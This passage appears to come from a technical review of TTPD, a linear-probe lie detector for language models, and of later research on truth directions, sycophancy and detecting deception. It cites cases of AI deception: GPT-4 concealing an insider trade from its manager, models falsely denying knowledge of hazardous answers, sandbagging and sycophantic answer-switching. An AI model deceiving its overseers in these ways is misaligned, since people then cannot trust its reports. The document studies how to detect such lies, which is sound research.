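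The accuracies in the earlier table cover only the 104 unambiguous replies, half of the total. TTPD got 93.8% of them right after training only on short factual statements, while always answering "true" would have scored 53%. Because the replies are so different from the training statements, this is good evidence that t_G carries information about truth well beyond the sentences used to find it.

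The role-play result is weaker evidence about how well a lie detector would work in use. The error of 1.5 points covers only retraining on different samples, not the chance involved in testing on these particular replies. If the 104 replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 97%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because up to four replies came from the same prompt and two prompts came from each scenario. TTPD's lead over MM is only three or four replies, too few to show that the polarity coordinate helps in role-play. Its lead over LR is about 15 replies.

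The sorting also removed the harder cases. In the paper's first version, TTPD's accuracy on the 18 ambiguous lies was 68%, but 18 lies are too few to clearly distinguish that from guessing. Many lies that matter in practice are of this kind. For example, an estate agent who mentions a minor problem from last year misleads the buyer more plausibly than one who denies everything. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting was sometimes subjective, and Bürger was developing the detector that these labels would be used to test.

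The paper calls these replies "real-world lies", which is generous because each prompt is a few sentences long and states the relevant fact outright. By contrast, in an experiment that helped motivate the paper, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, used an insider tip, and then told its manager that the trade was based on market analysis. A detector for such cases would have to find the false claim in a long exchange, and Bürger and colleagues did not test TTPD on anything similar.

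They also ran the role-play test on only one model, the instruction-trained LLaMA3-8B. For the other five models, they tested new topics and new types of statement but not lies the model itself produced. Their evidence that the truth subspace appears in several models therefore does not extend to detecting lies in role-play.

### Why the reported accuracy changed

The first version of the paper and the summary that Bürger posted online in July 2024 gave TTPD's role-play accuracy as 95 ± 2%. Bürger and colleagues revised the paper in October, and the final version and their conference slides report 93.8%. The figures for LR and CCS stayed the same, so the researchers probably used the same replies and only TTPD's result changed. The difference is about one reply in 104 and well within the variation between training runs.

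The abstract by Bürger and colleagues on the conference website shows a larger discrepancy, giving 95% for simple lies and only 82% for real-world lies. It probably dates from the paper's submission, before the July version. If the 82% refers to the same replies as the final 93.8%, the score rose while Bürger and colleagues could see how changes to the detector affected it. In that case the final figure may be somewhat optimistic, and new scenarios would be a better test. The 82% could also refer to a different selection of replies.

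### Does TTPD detect the lie or the incentive?

LLaMA3-8B mostly lied when the prompt gave it an incentive and mostly told the truth when it did not, so a detector that responded only to the incentive would also score well. To check for this, Bürger and colleagues looked at honest replies to prompts with an incentive. Such a detector would classify these replies as lies, and its accuracy on them would fall below 50%.

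TTPD's accuracy was 82 ± 5%, compared with 100% for MM, 77 ± 22% for CCS and 62 ± 17% for LR. The model gave only six such replies, so Bürger and colleagues advise caution. The 95% confidence interval for five correct out of six, roughly TTPD's result, extends down to about 44%, so the check cannot rule out an accuracy below 50%. It also doesn't support the idea that TTPD is better than MM.

The training data give a better reason to doubt the incentive explanation. TTPD learned from statements about cities, animals and chemical elements, which involve no incentive to lie, so it could not have learned to associate incentives with lies. But t_G could still happen to respond to something else in the prompts, such as pressure to sell or the mention of a hidden fault. Bürger and colleagues could have tested this by varying the incentive and the fault separately. For instance, an agent who badly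 needs to sell a termite-free house can honestly deny any infestation, and such prompts would produce far more than six honest replies.

### A threshold that does not transfer

Most of TTPD's errors in role-play come from its threshold rather than its direction. Bürger and colleagues found that truthful replies and lies separate almost perfectly along t_G, but the threshold learned from simple statements is in the wrong place for these replies.

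The paper's first version reports separate accuracies for truthful replies and lies, which illustrate the possible effect of such a shift. TTPD correctly classified 99% of the unambiguous truthful replies but only 90% of the unambiguous lies. It missed about five lies and raised at most one false alarm, as one would expect if the threshold was too low. Overall accuracy hides this imbalance, which matters because missed lies are usually the more serious error for a lie detector.

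The length of the text may contribute to the shift. In an appendix to the first version, Bürger and colleagues sorted the scientific facts by their number of tokens and measured how far the activation vectors extended along t_G. The squared projection was roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so a text with 90 tokens would have a projection about one third as large as a text with 10. With a threshold of −1, a lie that scored −2.4 in the short text would count as false, but in the long text it would score about −0.8 and count as true.

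Bürger and colleagues proposed multiplying the projection by the square root of the number of tokens to correct for this. They suspected that a longer text activates more concepts while the total size of the activation vector stays about the same, so each concept makes up a smaller share of it. They warned that the data was noisy and came from one narrow set of statements, and that the correction might fail if much of the text is irrelevant to what comes next.

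Later work has found a similar shift when only the format of the statements changed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a truth probe trained on plain text still had an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B when the statements appeared in chat format. But the scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer applied. In Llama, the probe worked on chat-formatted statements only in deeper layers, and at layers 24 to 30 it was no better than chance.

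One remedy is to set the threshold on ordinary replies instead of the training statements. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes detectors whose threshold is set so that they flag 1% of a model's replies to everyday instructions as lies. This requires no examples of lies and controls the rate of false alarms, at least on similar replies. How many lies the detector misses still depends on how well it separates lies from honest replies in the setting where it is used.

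## What later work supports and disputes

Most later papers that cite Bürger and colleagues test other kinds of truth probes, usually logistic regression. Their results help assess whether a general truth direction exists, but not how well TTPD finds it. Even papers that use TTPD may change the method. For example, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists TTPD as a baseline but describes a step, absent from the original, that makes the truth and polarity directions perpendicular. It also focuses on detecting hallucination, which need not involve lying.

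### Beyond simple statements

Poulis and colleagues came closest to repeating the original analysis. They fitted t_G and t_P at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of the truth-related variance each explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger's team used, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G explained more of the variance and t_P explained less. The behavior of a probe trained on affirmative city statements changed correspondingly. Between layers 4 and 10, it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers it ranked them correctly.

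Poulis's team concludes that the two-dimensional truth subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property. Their findings still support a general truth direction, because t_G is what remains in the later layers.

The evidence from larger models is less direct. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic, tested them on negated statements about the same topic, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

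| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Such a probe should beat chance only if t_G is longer than t_P, so the table suggests that t_G is more dominant in more capable models. But 0.5 is a low threshold, and the researchers read each model at a single layer (layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 33 of 80 in the 70B models). Layer 12 is about where t_G overtakes t_P, so reading the larger models at a slightly greater relative depth could explain part of the trend. The researchers also tried TTPD but left it out of their main comparison, partly because they expected no advantage from it in capable models, where t_A and t_G nearly coincide.

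They then tested whether probes trained on simple statements also work on question answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55.3% of its answers were correct. A probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers were probably mistakes rather than lies, and a probe that detects what the model represents as true can't identify those.

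Probes have more trouble detecting truth that requires several steps of reasoning. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations contain some information about the truth of the longer statements, but the probe trained on short lists misses it. However, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple city statements at layer 25. This is strong evidence for a shared direction, because sums and cities have so little in common.

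### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran a broader test, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They used definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", for instance, is a fictional truth. They also built two sets of lies:

- For the sycophancy set, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had proposed an answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer for the user's.
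- For the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so a true statement counts as a lie.

A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. It also worked on most of the existing tests of strategic deception, in which a model conceals insider trading, underperforms on purpose or lies while playing a role. But its AUROC was only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Earlier probes failed on these lies too, including one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025 to detect strategic deception. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, it did about as well on each kind as the best single probe.

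Later researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. They cite Bürger and colleagues for the point that poor transfer does not disprove a general direction. The earlier failure to transfer to negated statements is a good precedent for this point.

However, the success of joint training is only weak evidence for a shared direction, because a joint probe can combine separate ones. Suppose factual lies separate from truths only along (1, 0, 0) and sycophantic lies only along (0, 1, 0). Neither probe would transfer to the other kind, yet a joint probe along (1, 1, 0) would detect both, while missing a third kind that separates only along (0, 0, 1). A shared direction should also work on kinds of lie left out of training, as t_G did on number comparisons. But a probe trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements transferred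 poorly to sycophantic lies in the 70B chat model, with an AUROC of 0.62. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training seems to make the model represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods, and Ying and colleagues accept that reliable detection needs sycophantic examples in the training data.

### Several general directions

Ying and colleagues also found more than one general direction. They trained a probe on all the kinds of examples, removed its direction from every activation vector, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions are perpendicular to one another, and all five separated true from false across the kinds of examples. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

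This result is compatible with a single t_G, because it can also occur when truth shifts activations in only one way. Suppose true statements lie around (1, 1) and false ones around (−1, −1). If the first coordinate is less noisy, a probe may rely on (1, 0). After that direction is removed, a second probe can still separate the two groups using (0, 1). The two probes are perpendicular, but both detect the same shift along (1, 1). In the equation with two truth directions, t_G is the shift itself, which many different probes can detect.

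Other results are harder to explain by a single shift. After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues found directions that worked on one kind of truth and performed near chance on the rest. Erasing the information about one kind damaged transfer between some of the remaining kinds but not others. They conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality. Bürger's team had already found one narrow direction, which worked only for city statements. On this evidence, t_G is the part of the shift that many kinds of statement share, and each kind has further parts of its own.

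The angle between two truth directions is a poor guide to whether they are related. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity was near 0 for most pairs of probes, even for the probes for definitional and empirical statements, which transferred almost perfectly to each other's statements. The vectors they studied have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so most of a probe's weights hardly affect its scores. A cosine that gives more weight to directions with more variation predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

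Poulis and colleagues found that the truth directions for simple city statements became almost perpendicular to the originals when the prompt included the question "Is the following correct?" The angle alone is weak evidence against universality. The sharp drops in AUROC at some layers are better evidence that a prompt can change how truth appears in the activations.

### Longer conversations

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned the statements from the 2024 paper into conversations. They wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so LLaMA3-8B and Ministral-8B read the falsehoods but did not produce them. Three short formats end with the true or false statement, and three longer ones add unrelated small talk after it.

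A linear probe trained on the plain statements transferred well to the short formats but very poorly to the longer ones. Training it on a short conversation instead did not help, and TTPD also transferred poorly to the longer formats. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average vector for each topic and format. This removes any overall shift in the scores, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the failure.

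The truth direction may still be intact in these conversations. The activation vector at the end of the false reply is the same whatever follows it, but the probe reads the last token of the small talk, which need not hold any information about whether an earlier sentence was true. A detector could read the end of every sentence, but this would raise more false alarms. If each honest sentence had an independent 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, 87% of honest conversations with 100 sentences would contain at least one false alarm.

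As another remedy, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation with a fixed request for the model to check it for lies, and trained and tested the probe at the end of that request. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly in all three formats, though transfer between some short ones got slightly worse. A phrase about counting letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit comes from giving every conversation the same ending.

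The detector in *Did you lie?* also relies on a question asked afterwards. It reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie in the last message". Its median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest replies equal weight, was 82% across models. Asking about honesty or truthfulness instead gave 79%, so the wording matters little on average.

### Falsehoods and lies

TTPD learns from statements labeled true or false, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model has learned. A model that repeats a misconception from its training data outputs a falsehood without lying.

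The expectation-inverted set departs from the 2024 paper's definition of a lie because it counts true statements as lies. A perfect truth probe would therefore rank every example the wrong way round and have an AUROC of 0. The observed 0.55 suggests that the pretence disturbed the truth signal, or that the probes responded partly to truth and partly to what the user expected.

The labels also affect what a joint probe can learn. Let c be +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for the pretence, and suppose that activations follow

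a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ c t_C

Here t_C points from false to true under an ordinary prompt and from true to false under the pretence. A probe w that classifies both correctly by these labels needs

w · (t_C + t_G) > 0 and w · (t_C − t_G) > 0

So w · t_C must be larger than the absolute value of w · t_G. The joint probe must therefore respond more to whether a statement fits the prompt than to whether it is true. It may be a good honesty detector in this sense, but it isn't another estimate of t_G. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) draws a similar parallel between t_P and the answer a model is supposed to give in its assigned role.

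Experiments with instructed lies have a related ambiguity. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements under truthful instructions, deceptive instructions or no instruction about honesty. On affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the factually correct answer 97% of the time under truthful instructions and 10% under deceptive ones. TTPD and logistic regression both predicted the instructed answer under all three prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, TTPD was also more stable across layers than logistic regression on "and" and "or" statements and on more varied claims, which independently supports the method.

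Long and colleagues take these results to suggest that the model keeps the factual information and swaps the answer in later layers. However, they trained separate probes for each prompt. Under deceptive instructions, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. High accuracy therefore cannot show whether the activations represent the truth or the instructed answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends applying one fixed direction to honest and deceptive contexts, which would help to distinguish the two.

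A sycophantic model that gives up its answer when a supposed Stanford professor disagrees may have changed its mind rather than lied. Llama-3.3-70B gave in only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was more confident, as one would expect if it sometimes deferred to an expert. Ying and colleagues got similar results after keeping only confident answers or only cases where the original answer was correct, but neither filter shows what the model took to be true after the user's message. If it had accepted the user's answer as true, a truth probe would be right not to flag the reply.

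### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions although earlier tests showed that they know them. The same reply, "I do not know the answer," can therefore be a lie or honest depending on the question.

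Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used these cases to separate knowledge from wording. They took 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 whose answers nobody can know, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after both groups of questions, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a knowledge direction. Since both groups had the same denials, their wording can't account for the difference.

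They then tested it on identically worded lies and honest denials and compared it with 1,000 random directions. The table gives its AUROC and the AUROC that only 2.5% of the random directions exceeded.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

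The failure on Gemma is weak evidence because the test has only 34 lies and fixes only the opening sentence. The successes are also uncertain, because the lies and honest denials answer different questions and the direction may respond to the questions' subject matter. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on instructed lies and honest statements did about as well, scoring 0.779. The results from random directions show that a score well above 0.5 can easily arise by chance.

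Controlling the wording matters because wording alone can otherwise reveal which replies are lies. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in the full dataset are denials of knowledge, while most honest replies are not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The knowledge direction also responds to wording. Its AUROC on the full dataset was 0.865, but this fell to 0.349 when Al Zami and colleagues removed the part of the direction that distinguishes denials from assertions. On the identically worded replies, removing that part made almost no difference.

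A universal truth direction should detect these lies, since "I do not know the answer." is false if the model knows the answer. But that statement is about the model itself, while TTPD learns from facts about things like cities and animals. Al Zami and colleagues did not include TTPD in their comparison, so their results leave open whether t_G covers such statements. They also found that lie detection remains hard when false alarms must be rare. With cutoffs that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

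### Changing the activations

Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses their general direction, an experiment that Bürger and colleagues did not run for t_G. They shifted the activations at layer 15 along each direction and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered it by about 7%, because it made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

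They suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. The result is weak evidence about t_G, because their general direction also drew on sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Marks and Tegmark's earlier experiment on LLaMA-2-13B is more relevant to t_G, because their balanced subtraction gives the same direction, and adding it strongly shifted the model's verdicts on false statements. A model might well use t_G to judge a given statement but not to choose its own answer.

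Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied TTPD's truth direction in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into many separate features. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

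Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features while the model was under instructions to deceive. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features had a large effect partly because the researchers chose them for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 9%.

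The features that ranked high only for the probe are more informative about t_G. They still changed several times as many answers as random features did, so the model appears to use some of the information TTPD reads. But removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers switched from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve.
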